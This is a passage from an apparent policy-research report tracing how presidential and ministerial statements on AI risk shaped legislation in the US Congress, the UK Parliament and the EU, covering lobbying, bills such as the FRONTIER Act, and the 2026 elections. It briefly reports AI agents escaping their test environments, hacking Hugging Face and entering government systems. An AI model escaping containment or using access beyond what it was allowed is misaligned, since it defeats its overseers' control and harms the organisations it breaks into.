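House Republicans adjusted easily to the June order. The House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) summarised it for members less than three months after House leaders had welcomed the light-touch framework. Supporting both was consistent, because the order was voluntary and the framework had already asked for security agencies to understand frontier models. Their support for the order is therefore weaker evidence that they will back whatever position the president holds than support for a mandatory testing order would have been.

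The administration's next actions provoked Congress more than its statements had. In June it imposed export controls on two of Anthropic's models, and the company withdrew them from public use worldwide until the government lifted the controls on 30 June. Lau, Frame and Lennett (2026) report in *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that four House members from both parties demanded to know the legal basis for the controls. Trahan objected that the administration was deciding company by company, with "No law. No process. No oversight." Several legislators saw a chance to reclaim authority over AI. The administration had asked Congress for very little on frontier safety, but it gave Congress a reason to legislate by acting without it.

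### Industry money

Lobbying is the most serious rival explanation for Congress's inaction, because companies pressed legislators under both presidents. OpenAI disclosed spending $260,000 on federal lobbying in 2023 and $1.76 million in 2024. Meta spent far more, about $24 million in 2024 across all subjects.

Election money came later and in larger amounts. Leading the Future, a super PAC, said it raised $125 million in 2025. Super PACs can spend unlimited amounts on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. The group's backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and it supports candidates who want one national policy instead of state rules. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Leading the Future's 2025 total is about six times as large as that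 gift, so if money alone decides elections, legislators risk more by supporting strict rules than by opposing them.

Leading the Future's spending can't have produced the chairs' views, because the group started in August 2025, a month after the Senate rejected the moratorium and three months after Guthrie's committee wrote it. The spending may have made those views harder to abandon, and it may have made other members afraid to back frontier bills. Ordinary lobbying began earlier and could have shaped the chairs' views from the start. The US Chamber of Commerce and the Information Technology Industry Council supported Cruz's plan when he announced it, and Law360's *White House Pushes Congress To Override State AI Laws* reports that NetChoice, whose members include Google and Amazon, applauded the White House framework.

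The moratorium was the top priority of Microsoft and Meta, among others, and White House advisers wanted it too, but governors, state legislators and parents with far less money defeated it. This is evidence against the view that either the White House or the companies control Republicans in Congress. The evidence is limited, however, because the proposal would have taken power away from the states, and because stopping a federal safety bill, which may require only one committee chair, is easier than passing a preemption law.

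The postponed order in May suggests that some of the executive's statements result from lobbying. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) observed that even an order which claimed no mandatory authority couldn't survive "a few last-minute calls". BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that Sacks, who had left his White House post, was among those who raised concerns. If companies can change what the president signs within hours, his position may match a committee's only because the same people lobbied both.

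The companies' message has also changed with the administration. Sam Altman told senators in May 2023 that a new agency should license powerful models. Two years later, three months after Vance's speech in Paris, he told Cruz's committee that requiring government approval before a model's release would be disastrous. His company's commercial position and competition from China had also changed, which could also help explain the shift. But if firms ask for less regulation when they see that a president won't support it, some of what looks like independent lobbying is the president's indirect influence on Congress, and a study that controlled for lobbying would underestimate that influence.

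## Case report: the US Congress from July to December 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. In September, Trump dismissed warnings that AI could destroy humanity, and in November, Democrats won both chambers of Congress. Much of the legislative agenda was already advancing or stalled before Trump's posts, so an account that starts with them will overstate his influence.

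| Date | Incidents, industry and voters | President | Congress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16–21 July | Hugging Face discloses the hack; OpenAI says its agents did it | | Mark Warner introduces a bill on testing frontier models (21 July) |
| 23 July | | | Members introduce the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act |
| 9 September | A researcher's resignation from Anthropic is in the news | | Members of both parties put forward proposals |
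| 12–13 September | Amodei calls for slower development and his rivals agree | | Speaker Johnson says Congress can't rush AI legislation |
| 14 September | AI-related stocks fall | Trump posts that AI needs only a strong and smart president as its guardrail | Thune says Congress has a job to do |
| 16 September | | | Rand Paul blocks John Kennedy's kill-switch bill |
| 29 September | Six company heads sign a voluntary accord | Trump signs it too | Ted Cruz blocks Warner's bill for an AI Safety Board |
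| 3 November | Democrats win the House and the Senate | | |
| 19 November | | | Trahan outlines a rewrite of the FRONTIER Act |

### The hack and the bills that came before it

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in before it knew who was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI took responsibility and said it had "intentionally not enabled" safeguards during the test, according to Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).

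On the day of that announcement, Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced a bill that would require government testing of the most advanced models before release. *Inside Sen. Mark Warner's AI plan* (Curi, 2026) describes the bill as part of a broad plan that Warner launched while making AI a defining issue of his re-election campaign. He can hardly have written it in response to OpenAI's admission that day. The FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced two days later, grew out of a draft they had published in early June.

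The hack doesn't explain why these bills existed, but it gave their supporters a better argument. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, called the hack the kind of incident that "shouldn't stay behind closed doors" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). This fits Kingdon's account of agendas, in which a new problem gets further if somebody has a solution ready.

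The bigger reaction came seven weeks later, partly because Congress is usually away in August. In early September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying that people who build AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" by the end of the decade (Reuters, *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*, 2026). On 9 September alone, the Democrat Ro Khanna called for a new federal regulator, the Republican Anna Paulina Luna for a special session of Congress on AI, and the Democrat Chris Van Hollen for urgent safety talks with China. Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, said "This is scary stuff" on daytime television.

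Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* quotes a policy adviser who thought most politicians had never heard from an AI researcher before that day. That may be true, but a Senate subcommittee had heard from Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell in 2023, with much less effect. Coxon's warning came from inside a frontier developer and followed a hack that made it harder to dismiss. It is unclear how much of the reaction was due to the resignation and how much to the hack.

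The hack's effect on committee priorities is easier to see. Josh Hawley wrote to Sam Altman that his Senate subcommittee on disaster management was investigating the attack on Hugging Face. The inquiry is about the incident itself, and Hawley opened it before Trump's September posts. But he had been looking for reasons to investigate AI companies for years, and a chair less interested in AI might not have investigated the same incident.

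The newspaper saw "little indication" that a gridlocked Congress would pass a law on AI models, because members disagreed about what to limit and had little time left before the elections. It said this before Trump posted anything about a hoax.

### What changed after 14 September

In his posts, Trump responded more to the developers than to Congress. He called the danger a hoax and asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy" (WLRN, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, 2026). His claim that existing powers were adequate probably mattered most to committee chairs. Reuters took it to suggest that he wouldn't sign a bill setting new rules.

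The evidence on what he would sign was mixed, because he had previously said he favoured kill switches, or ways to shut down an AI system.

Johnson was already reluctant to legislate before Trump's posts. He told NBC on 13 September, a day before them, that AI legislation can't be rushed. He could still have been anticipating the president's position, which he already knew. The administration had been playing down AI risk since early 2025, and Johnson had welcomed its light-touch framework in March.

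In the Senate, Cruz, Majority Leader John Thune and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill on catastrophic risk. The terms Reuters described on 15 September went well beyond anything Trump had asked for. The bill would let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, and send government auditors to test their models. The negotiators were also considering giving federal courts a role when the government wanted to block a model's release, and barring states from enforcing their own laws on some of the same risks.

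*Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that senators might introduce the bill as early as the following week. The next day, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reported that Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, had posted her concerns about the bill on social media, and that senators disagreed over how far to go. By 29 September the talks had stalled. In *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026), Cruz said that the two parties had no agreement yet and that his committee couldn't take up a bill until the "lame duck", the session between the election and the start of the new Congress, adding, "I'm frustrated by that."

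The disagreement is older than Trump's posts, but the posts may have made it worse. If Cruz and Thune concluded that Trump would sign only a weak bill, or none, they had less reason to make concessions, and Cantwell already had concerns about what was on offer. The effect of a veto threat would then look to outsiders like an ordinary failure to agree, and Cruz could truthfully blame the lack of agreement. The senators were working from an unpublished draft, so outsiders can't check this by comparing its terms before and after 14 September.

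Republicans who already had bills kept working on them. Thune told reporters on the day of the posts that Congress could put guardrails around the more consequential threats "without in any way harming" America's position in the AI race. Two days later John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked the Senate to pass his bill requiring a kill switch in advanced models. He warned that self-improving AI systems could, in the worst case, escape human control. Trump had just called a similar claim a hoax, though he had once supported a kill switch.

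Another Republican, Rand Paul, blocked Kennedy's "kill switch" bill. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Paul argued Congress should understand the technology better before imposing broad requirements, and asked whether doctors would need a kill switch for software that analyses prescriptions. He offered a bipartisan committee to study the risks of superintelligent AI, which Kennedy rejected as a further delay. Paul had voted against Trump's tax bill in 2025, so it is unlikely that he was taking orders from the president.

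Reuters' *'I'm not a doomer'*, published on 17 September, did report that many Republicans were hesitant about regulation, "following the lead" of Trump. But that was the article's own explanation. Of the two House Republicans it quoted, Roger Williams wanted to let the private sector compete and grow, and Ralph Norman said he was for limited government. Republicans made both arguments long before Trump had a view on AI. Members who were deferring to him would also have a reason to make them, so the quotations are weak evidence either way.

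### 29 September

Two weeks after his posts, Trump had lunch at the White House with Johnson, several members of his cabinet and a group of technology executives. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reports what Trump and Johnson said afterward. When a reporter asked Trump why the public should trust technology leaders to regulate themselves, he replied, "Because they're outstanding people." Johnson told reporters that Congress would "keep steady hands at the wheel" and would assess and deliberate further. He praised the industry's statement of principles but didn't commit to a bill.

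Later that day the White House released the accord, which commits the companies to internal controls and outside review of their safety work. The accord is voluntary and starts from the premise that each company is responsible for developing its own technology safely, but it includes the line "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations."

Although Trump seemed on 14 September to rule out any new law, he has since signed an accord that allows for one. In the bargaining models, a committee chair who had put the chance of Trump signing a bill near zero might now raise it a little, at least for a bill that copied the accord. But the accord's phrase "over time" commits Trump to no date. The accord also gives Congress an excuse to wait, much as Biden's order did in 2023, because members can now tell worried voters that the companies have promised to have their models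 checked.

Of the theories set out earlier, the party mechanism fits Johnson best. In March he had promised to work on the AI laws Trump asked for, so his caution in September applied only to the part of AI policy where Trump wanted no law. He also had a separate reason to avoid a vote, because a safety bill could have divided his members five weeks before an election. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that 107 House Democrats asked him on 16 September to cancel the coming recess and vote on AI safeguards. Because he was defending a majority, their request gave him another reason to avoid the subject.

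#### Warner's request

On the same day, Warner asked the Senate for unanimous consent to pass a bill so new that it had no number. Unanimous consent lets the Senate pass a bill at once, without committee approval or a recorded vote, as long as no senator objects. Senators often use it for uncontroversial business, but also for bills they know will fail, because it forces an opponent to come to the floor and object in public.

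The bill would have created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department with the power to set enforceable standards. Developers would have had to give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release, and to report safety incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if an incident posed an imminent threat to national security. This was stricter than Warner's July proposal, which made testing mandatory but left incident reporting voluntary.

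Cruz objected that the bill would give the board and the Commerce Department too much authority, and said he preferred a role for "independent judges". He also wanted any federal standard to deal with the patchwork of state laws. He described AI development as an economic and ideological race with China, and said Congress must not legislate "hastily or in a closed manner". He said he shared the concerns about AI safety and was still working on his own bill with Thune and Klobuchar.

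Most of these reasons predate Trump's posts. Reuters had reported on 11 September that the negotiators were discussing federal courts and limits on state laws, and Cruz had suggested a pause on state AI laws in May 2025. A chair also has an obvious interest in blocking a bill that would bypass his committee and reorganise the department it oversees, particularly when he is writing a rival bill. Gatekeeping therefore explains his objection without the president's influence. The objection is weaker evidence about the bargaining mechanism, because if Cruz had been sure of a veto, he would have had little reason to spend more time on his own bill, unless he wanted credit for trying.

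Even if Cruz was deferring to Trump, someone would almost certainly have objected whatever Trump had said. Warner needed all 100 senators to stay silent, and two weeks earlier Paul had objected to a much narrower bill from his own party. The episode is therefore poor evidence of how much the president's words hurt AI safety bills, even though a senator from his party blocked one on the day of his accord.

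Warner's motives are easier to identify. He told Reuters that talk of human extinction was "over the top", so he and Trump weren't so far apart on the most extreme risk, but he worried about swarms of AI agents taking over a bank, a water system or a hospital. He also said that worries about AI were "now at tipping point for Americans". Voters' priorities can explain his request without any prompting from the president. *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026) reports that he promised two days later to keep pushing, and that the Senate had passed two of his other bills, on health care cybersecurity and the tax agency's customer service.

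Hawley published an article in the *Washington Post* that day calling for mandatory testing of models before release on national security grounds, and said he would introduce a bill on AI companies' liability. He had wanted binding rules since 2023, and none of the ways a president discourages legislators seems to have worked on him. Thom Tillis, another Republican, was more typical. He doubted that one meeting could solve AI regulation, and spoke of starting a process, with industry self-imposed standards and "some sort of a certification". Trump's accord required about as much from a senator as Tillis's position, which was to accept that there is a problem but leave the timing and most of the content to others.

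### From the June draft to the FRONTIER Act

The House had a proposal further along than anything in the Senate. On 4 June, two days after Trump signed his order on voluntary testing, Obernolte and Trahan had released a 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) calls it "long-expected", so the order didn't prompt it.

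The draft had four parts, on frontier AI, the workforce, cybersecurity, and research and international cooperation. The first part defined catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm had to come from a model that helped make a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack, or took harmful action without meaningful human oversight. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish plans for managing these risks and hire licensed auditors to check them every six months. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) adds that breaking the rules could cost a company up to $1 million per violation per day.

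As a single bill, the draft might have gone to as many as eight House committees, so its sponsors divided it by subject. The House Science Committee approved its share in July. Saxena says that the draft became eleven bills and that this committee approved eleven, which can't both be right if other committees received any. By 17 September, none of the bills had reached the floor.

The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, is a revised version of the draft's frontier part, introduced as a separate bill. Obernolte's office said it was "developed as part of" the larger framework, and Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* describes it as the legislative text for one part of the draft. The six sponsors listed in LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) are the same six members who released the draft. The House referred the bill to the Energy and Commerce Committee and secondarily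 to the Science Committee.

Obernolte's bill covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold in the Biden order that Trump revoked. It would also let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if there was an "imminent catastrophic risk". Obernolte belongs to his party's leadership as chair of the House Republican Policy Committee, and he proposed this power seven weeks after Trump signed an order that kept everything voluntary. On 17 September, three days after the "HOAX" post, he still hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December. A party cue strong enough to move Republicans in general should have made him at least more cautious in public.

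The most contested part was always preemption, and its wording changed twice:

| Version | What states would lose | What they would keep |
|---|---|---|
| June draft | Laws specifically regulating how companies develop AI models, for three years unless Congress renewed the ban | Rules on the use of AI, and general laws such as those on privacy and civil rights |
| H.R. 9925, July | The power to put "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting | General laws, rules for companies and people that use AI, protections for minors, and rules for the state's own purchases |
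| Trahan's outline, November | Laws less protective than the federal one | Laws more protective than the federal one |

Lawyers call the last version floor preemption because the federal law sets a minimum that states can exceed. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) raises the awkward question of who would decide whether a state's law is "more protective".

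The pressure to narrow the clause came from Trahan's own side. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, was running advertisements against preemption in her home state before the draft came out, and its president called preemption a "generational mistake". *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that Ted Lieu and the other leaders of a House Democratic commission on AI said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue". Scott Peters, a Democratic sponsor, credited researchers and civil society groups with improving the text before July.

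None of this depended on Trump's September posts. Trahan didn't publish her rewrite until 19 November, sixteen days after the election. Lau and colleagues cite a report that she might go ahead without Obernolte, who hadn't agreed to the changes. The new version would also require more reporting of safety incidents, as well as disclosure and audits when a company uses AI systems to build new models with little human involvement.

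Party control is the simplest explanation for the timing. Trahan needed a Republican partner to get a hearing in a Republican House, but she won't need one from January. She may have been planning the change for months, but she had much less to lose by making it once her party had won the House.

Fear of a veto should have discouraged Trahan's rewrite. Trump has asked Congress to displace state AI laws, and the rewrite would leave the strictest ones in force, so he is less likely to sign it than the July bill. Trahan may expect to soften the rewrite in negotiations, or she may want credit from her voters even if the bill fails. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) counts the rewrite among a series of setbacks for the technology companies that want a single national standard.

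### The election

Democrats won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173 and will hold the Senate 56 to 44, according to Lau and colleagues. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) also reports that Democrats will control Congress from January 2027.

On those numbers, Democrats could pass the FRONTIER Act through the House without any Republican votes. In the Senate they would need four Republicans to end a filibuster. If Trump vetoed the bill, they would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to override him. The election takes away Johnson's power to keep a safety bill off the floor and Cruz's power to keep one in committee, but leaves the president's veto almost intact. If Trump has been holding back AI safety laws mainly through his party's control of the agenda, there should be much more activity in 2027. If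 the veto has been the main obstacle, Congress may hold many more hearings but pass little that Trump hasn't agreed to.

#### What voters wanted

Even before the summer's incidents, polls suggest, voters wanted more regulation. In an Annenberg survey from earlier in 2026, which Hendrix cites, 65% of Americans said the government had done too little to regulate AI (77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans). In September an AP-NORC poll found that 64% thought AI was developing "too fast". More than half of voters in November's exit poll called AI and data centres important to their vote.

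After a year under a Republican administration that wanted fewer rules, about half of Republican voters thought the government was regulating AI too little. A Republican legislator who wanted a safety law had less to fear from those voters than one would expect from the president's position.

None of the three questions was about catastrophe, though. People who answered "too fast" may have been thinking about their jobs, and the exit poll's question would also count voters who were angry about their electricity bills. Because the polls used different questions at different times, they can't establish whether opinion changed after the hack or after Trump's posts. They are good evidence that members had a reason to work on AI that didn't come from the White House, but much weaker evidence that voters chose Democrats to prevent a catastrophe.

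#### New chairs and their plans

No chair is official until the new Congress meets on 3 January, but The Rio Times expects Cantwell to take over the Senate Commerce Committee, the committee that matters most here (*US Democrats' Committee Chairs Take Shape*, 2026). She was among those who thought the Cruz–Klobuchar bill needed more work, and she has published her own framework for "catastrophic" risks from AI, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. As chair, she could decide from January which AI bills the committee considers, whatever Trump says about the danger.

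Other incoming chairs have different priorities. Zoe Lofgren, who is likely to lead the House Science Committee, told FedScoop (*House Democrats plot to make Trump’s science cuts ‘more difficult’*) that the committee would conduct oversight of the administration's cuts to science. She named AI, quantum technology and fusion as her three legislative priorities, but thought politicisation might make AI trickier than the other two.

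The inquiry into Nvidia's chip exports is already competing for several committees' time. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) lists what lawmakers have said they will investigate. Of the six entries dated from 24 November to 1 December, four concern Nvidia, one concerns Google's dealings with schools, one concerns surveillance by the Department of Homeland Security, and none concerns catastrophic AI risk. One week during a scandal is a small and unrepresentative sample, and Lau and colleagues report that Democrats also plan to examine how AI companies disclose safety incidents. Still, committees have limited hearing days and investigators, which could keep catastrophic risk off the agenda even in a Congress whose leaders take it seriously.

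One way around this would be a committee that deals only with AI. House Democrats were considering a temporary select committee in September, and Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become Speaker, declined to rule it out as late as October. Incoming chairs who would lose jurisdiction to it have been lobbying against it. In the Senate, Van Hollen supported a joint committee with members from both chambers, but Chuck Schumer, who defeated him for the party leadership on 1 December, hasn't taken a position. Democrats are arguing over who in their party should handle AI, and Trump has no part in the dispute.

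In November, House members from both parties launched an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, led by Democrats George Whitesides and Don Beyer and Republican Nathaniel Moran. Its more than two dozen members plan to help write bills and to advise Congress quickly when an AI system malfunctions or someone compromises it. Zelizer and Fong found that legislators learn from colleagues they consider well informed, so the caucus could have influence even though it can't hold up a bill or send one to the floor. For Moran and any other Republicans who join, membership is also a public sign that they don't regard AI risk as a hoax.

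By early December lawmakers still hadn't agreed on preemption or on which safety rules belonged in a final bill. Owen Daniels of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told AP that Democrats might do well to align their proposals with the White House's March framework, though they might struggle to convince voters that such a law addressed all of the public's concerns. Daniels was treating the framework as a guide to what Trump would sign, which gives it some influence even over legislators who don't believe what Trump says about the danger. The framework asks for almost nothing on frontier safety, so following it closely would mean leaving out most of the FRONTIER Act.

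## Case reports: the United Kingdom, the European Union and Australia

In Britain, Australia and the European Union, the executive can usually prevent an AI law by not proposing one. Its statements about AI risk may therefore only reflect decisions it has already made, so the work of parliamentary committees is a better test of whether those statements have any influence.

### The United Kingdom

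On 26 October 2023 Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. LBC's *Rishi Sunak warns AI safety should be world priority* (2023) reports that he also warned that AI could make it easier to build chemical or biological weapons. But Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, called himself "unashamedly optimistic" about technology. A week later he hosted governments and developers at Bletchley Park for the first international summit on AI safety.

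In the same speech, Sunak ruled out an early law. "The UK's answer is not to rush to regulate," he said, according to GB News' *Sunak issues terrifying AI warning over risk of 'EXTINCTION'*, and he asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they didn't yet fully understand. He set up an AI Safety Institute instead. The King's Speech of 7 November, which sets out the government's legislative programme, included no AI bill. A researcher who coded Sunak's speech as a warning and predicted more legislation would have been wrong, even though Sunak had stated his intentions openly.

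The Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee was already considering AI risk when Sunak spoke. Its interim report, published two months earlier in August 2023, listed existential risk among twelve challenges for AI policy and urged ministers to include a tightly focused AI bill in the next King's Speech.

The summit did affect one session of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee by giving it a new witness. On 8 November, six days after the summit ended, the committee questioned Matt Clifford, who had been Sunak's representative for it. The transcript, in the committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023), starts at question 653, so the committee had already put 652 questions to other witnesses.

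By May 2024 the committee was asking for less. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence* announced a final report that endorsed the government's approach of leaving AI to each industry's existing regulator, but advised the next government to be ready to legislate if that failed. The committee had a Conservative chair and may have moved towards a Conservative prime minister's position. But this was the last report of that Parliament, and with a general election weeks away there was no prospect of a bill before the vote.

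The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee openly disagreed with Sunak's warnings. In February 2024 it concluded that the government's "apocalyptic concerns about threats to human existence" were exaggerated, according to ITPro's *The UK government's AI goals are being stifled by 'apocalyptic concerns'*. The committee thought cyberattacks, terrorism and child abuse material were more pressing, and worried that Britain could miss an "AI goldrush". The cheap-talk models predict that a warning from someone known to favour industry should be especially persuasive, but it did not persuade these peers, who had taken their own evidence.

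#### Labour's promise

In February 2024, when Labour was in opposition, Peter Kyle, later technology secretary, said that a Labour government would legally require AI companies to share test results. Labour's manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models" (Bird & Bird's *Labour’s plans for AI regulation in the King’s speech*).

After Labour won the July 2024 election, its first King's Speech said that the government would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for developers of the most powerful models. This wording committed ministers to seeking legislation but set no timetable. Euronews (2024) noted that the speech did not include the AI bill that many people had expected.

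Kyle said he would shortly consult on the proposals. More than a year later, a parliamentarian complained in PoliticsHome's *Labour must deliver its promised AI bill* that no consultation had opened and that written questions about its date had received only general replies. The Guardian had reported in February 2025 that ministers were delaying the bill to stay close to the Trump administration. If so, an American president's position affected the British legislative agenda without any British minister having to play down the risk.

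Three days after Vance's speech in Paris, Kyle renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, which still had no legal powers. Ministers said it would concentrate on serious dangers such as chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Judged by these subjects, the change moved the institute closer to catastrophic misuse, although the new name sounds like a retreat from catastrophic risk.

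In December 2025 Kyle's successor, Liz Kendall, all but confirmed that there would be no AI bill, according to Influence's *December AI policy update* (2025). This history fits Chueri and Törnberg's finding that governing parties talk about AI as an opportunity more than opposition parties do, although one party's change of position is a single case.

MPs and peers kept raising AI. On 10 December 2025 an independent MP, Iqbal Mohamed, opened a debate on AI safety in Westminster Hall, a second debating chamber where MPs can't call a vote on the topic (Parallel Parliament, 2025). In January 2026 the minister Kanishka Narayan said, in answer to a written question about AI regulation, that the government doesn't speculate on legislation ahead of future sessions (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). When peers asked about AI legislation in July, a minister pointed to a bill on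 regulation for growth (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). A count of parliamentary mentions would include all this as activity on the legislative agenda, though none of it could lead to a law without the government's help.

#### September to November 2026

Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026 and gave Narayan, now minister for AI, a seat at Cabinet meetings. The government's AI update of 7 September listed no bill on frontier models. The next day Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, was due to propose a bill, drafted by the campaign group ControlAI, that would ban the development of superintelligent AI. Such bills usually have little chance without government backing, and members often use them to raise awareness, according to MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026). More than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham to back the bill.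 The government replied that a ban was not the right approach (Stan, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, 2026).

Sobel also chairs the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which on 14 September called for a dedicated AI bill and a single regulator. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), was not a response to the update a week earlier, since it came out of an inquiry that began in July 2025 and included ten hearings and more than 70 written submissions. The report is mostly about discrimination, privacy and redress, with examples such as the profiling of prisoners and facial recognition in public places. Sobel was therefore asking for two different laws in the same fortnight, and only the proposed ban was directly about catastrophic risk.

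The government had two months to respond to the committee. Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* says the deadline passed with no commitments.

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which followed on 18 November, deals much more directly with catastrophic risk. It finds that Britain has no legislative framework for frontier AI and identifies ten gaps, including the lack of any power to inspect models before release or to halt their deployment. The AI Security Institute depends on developers' goodwill for access. The committee wants an AI safety and security bill in the next session, with a separate regulator that could pause high-risk training, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*.

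Seven of this committee's eleven members, including its chair, Liam Byrne, belong to the governing party. They attributed their concern mainly to events: AI agents had escaped test environments and entered government systems. The committee's evidence supports this explanation. In April it was hearing witnesses on AI, business and the workforce, and by November it was writing about containment and powers to stop a model. The reorganisation of Whitehall may also have contributed to this change, because Burnham's government replaced the technology department and gave science and innovation to the department this committee scrutinises.

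The government's language was also changing. On 12 October Narayan said "We will legislate wherever necessary" and told developers not to release systems whose risks they couldn't control. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, replied that the announcement had "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers" (ITPro, *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*). Byrne's committee had started its inquiry well before Narayan's statement, though it may have seen the statement as an opportunity.

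On 30 November, Burnham gave a warning at least as grave as Sunak's. He told the Liaison Committee, which consists mainly of the chairs of other select committees, that AI was nearing a point where systems might improve themselves without human control. The Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reported that his source was the AI Security Institute, which believed, but wasn't certain, that AI could outpace people's ability to oversee it.

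10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists his proposals to chair a new Cabinet committee on AI and to seek an international "Manchester Compact" during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. The only bill it lists is the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, already before Parliament, which would require providers of essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours. It includes no bill to regulate frontier developers, although Byrne's committee had asked for one twelve days earlier.

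Official concern about catastrophe nevertheless came closest to becoming law in the cyber bill. In October ministers promised amendments to protect organisations against "loss-of-control" risks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. Polo thought the reporting duties might fall only on the victims of an incident and not on the company whose model caused it. Still, a government can address a new risk much faster by amending a bill already in progress than by writing a new one.

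### The European Union

Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, gave her warning six weeks before Sunak. In her State of the Union address to the European Parliament on 13 September 2023, she quoted the sentence about extinction that the heads of the leading AI companies had signed in May. Sunak used the same sentence, so neither speech is evidence of an independent assessment of the danger.

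The Union was then negotiating its AI Act, so the text can be compared before and after she spoke. The Commission's original 2021 proposal had no specific rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. National governments added some provisions on general-purpose systems in December 2022. In April 2023, after the open letter calling for a pause, a dozen members of the European Parliament working on the act called for rules tailored to very powerful AI. On 14 June, still before the speech, Parliament voted 499 to 28 for a position that would have required developers of what it called foundation models to assess and reduce foreseeable risks.

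The final act, agreed in December 2023, presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations carries "systemic risk", and requires the developer to test it, reduce that risk, secure it and report serious incidents. An introductory passage mentions weapons of mass destruction and problems of control. Parliament's June text had no separate tier for such models, so the rules moved towards addressing catastrophic risk in the three months after von der Leyen's warning.

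Von der Leyen probably did not prompt the AI Act's stricter duties on the largest models. In her speech, she asked legislators to adopt the act quickly and proposed an international panel of experts, but she didn't ask for those duties. Biden's executive order, which had its own computing threshold, came out seven weeks later, and the Bletchley summit followed within days. Negotiators could have taken the idea of a threshold from several places.

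The strongest resistance came from other executives. In November 2023 the French, German and Italian governments proposed that developers of foundation models follow codes of conduct instead of binding rules. They were concerned about competitiveness, and France and Germany had promising AI companies, Mistral and Aleph Alpha. National ministers sit in the Council, which must approve most EU laws, so part of the executive is also part of the legislature. If von der Leyen's warning had been a strong cue, these three governments should have been among the first to follow it. The final act imposes binding duties and allows developers to use codes of practice to comply, which looks like a compromise between Parliament and the Council.

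#### A withdrawal and a delay

The AI Liability Directive is a better test of the Commission's power. The Commission proposed it in 2022 to help people who sue over harm from AI, partly by letting courts order companies to disclose evidence. On 11 February 2025 the Commission announced in its annual work programme that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. It must have prepared the programme before Vance spoke in Paris that same day, although some people connected the two events. American pressure over the preceding weeks is harder to rule out as a cause.

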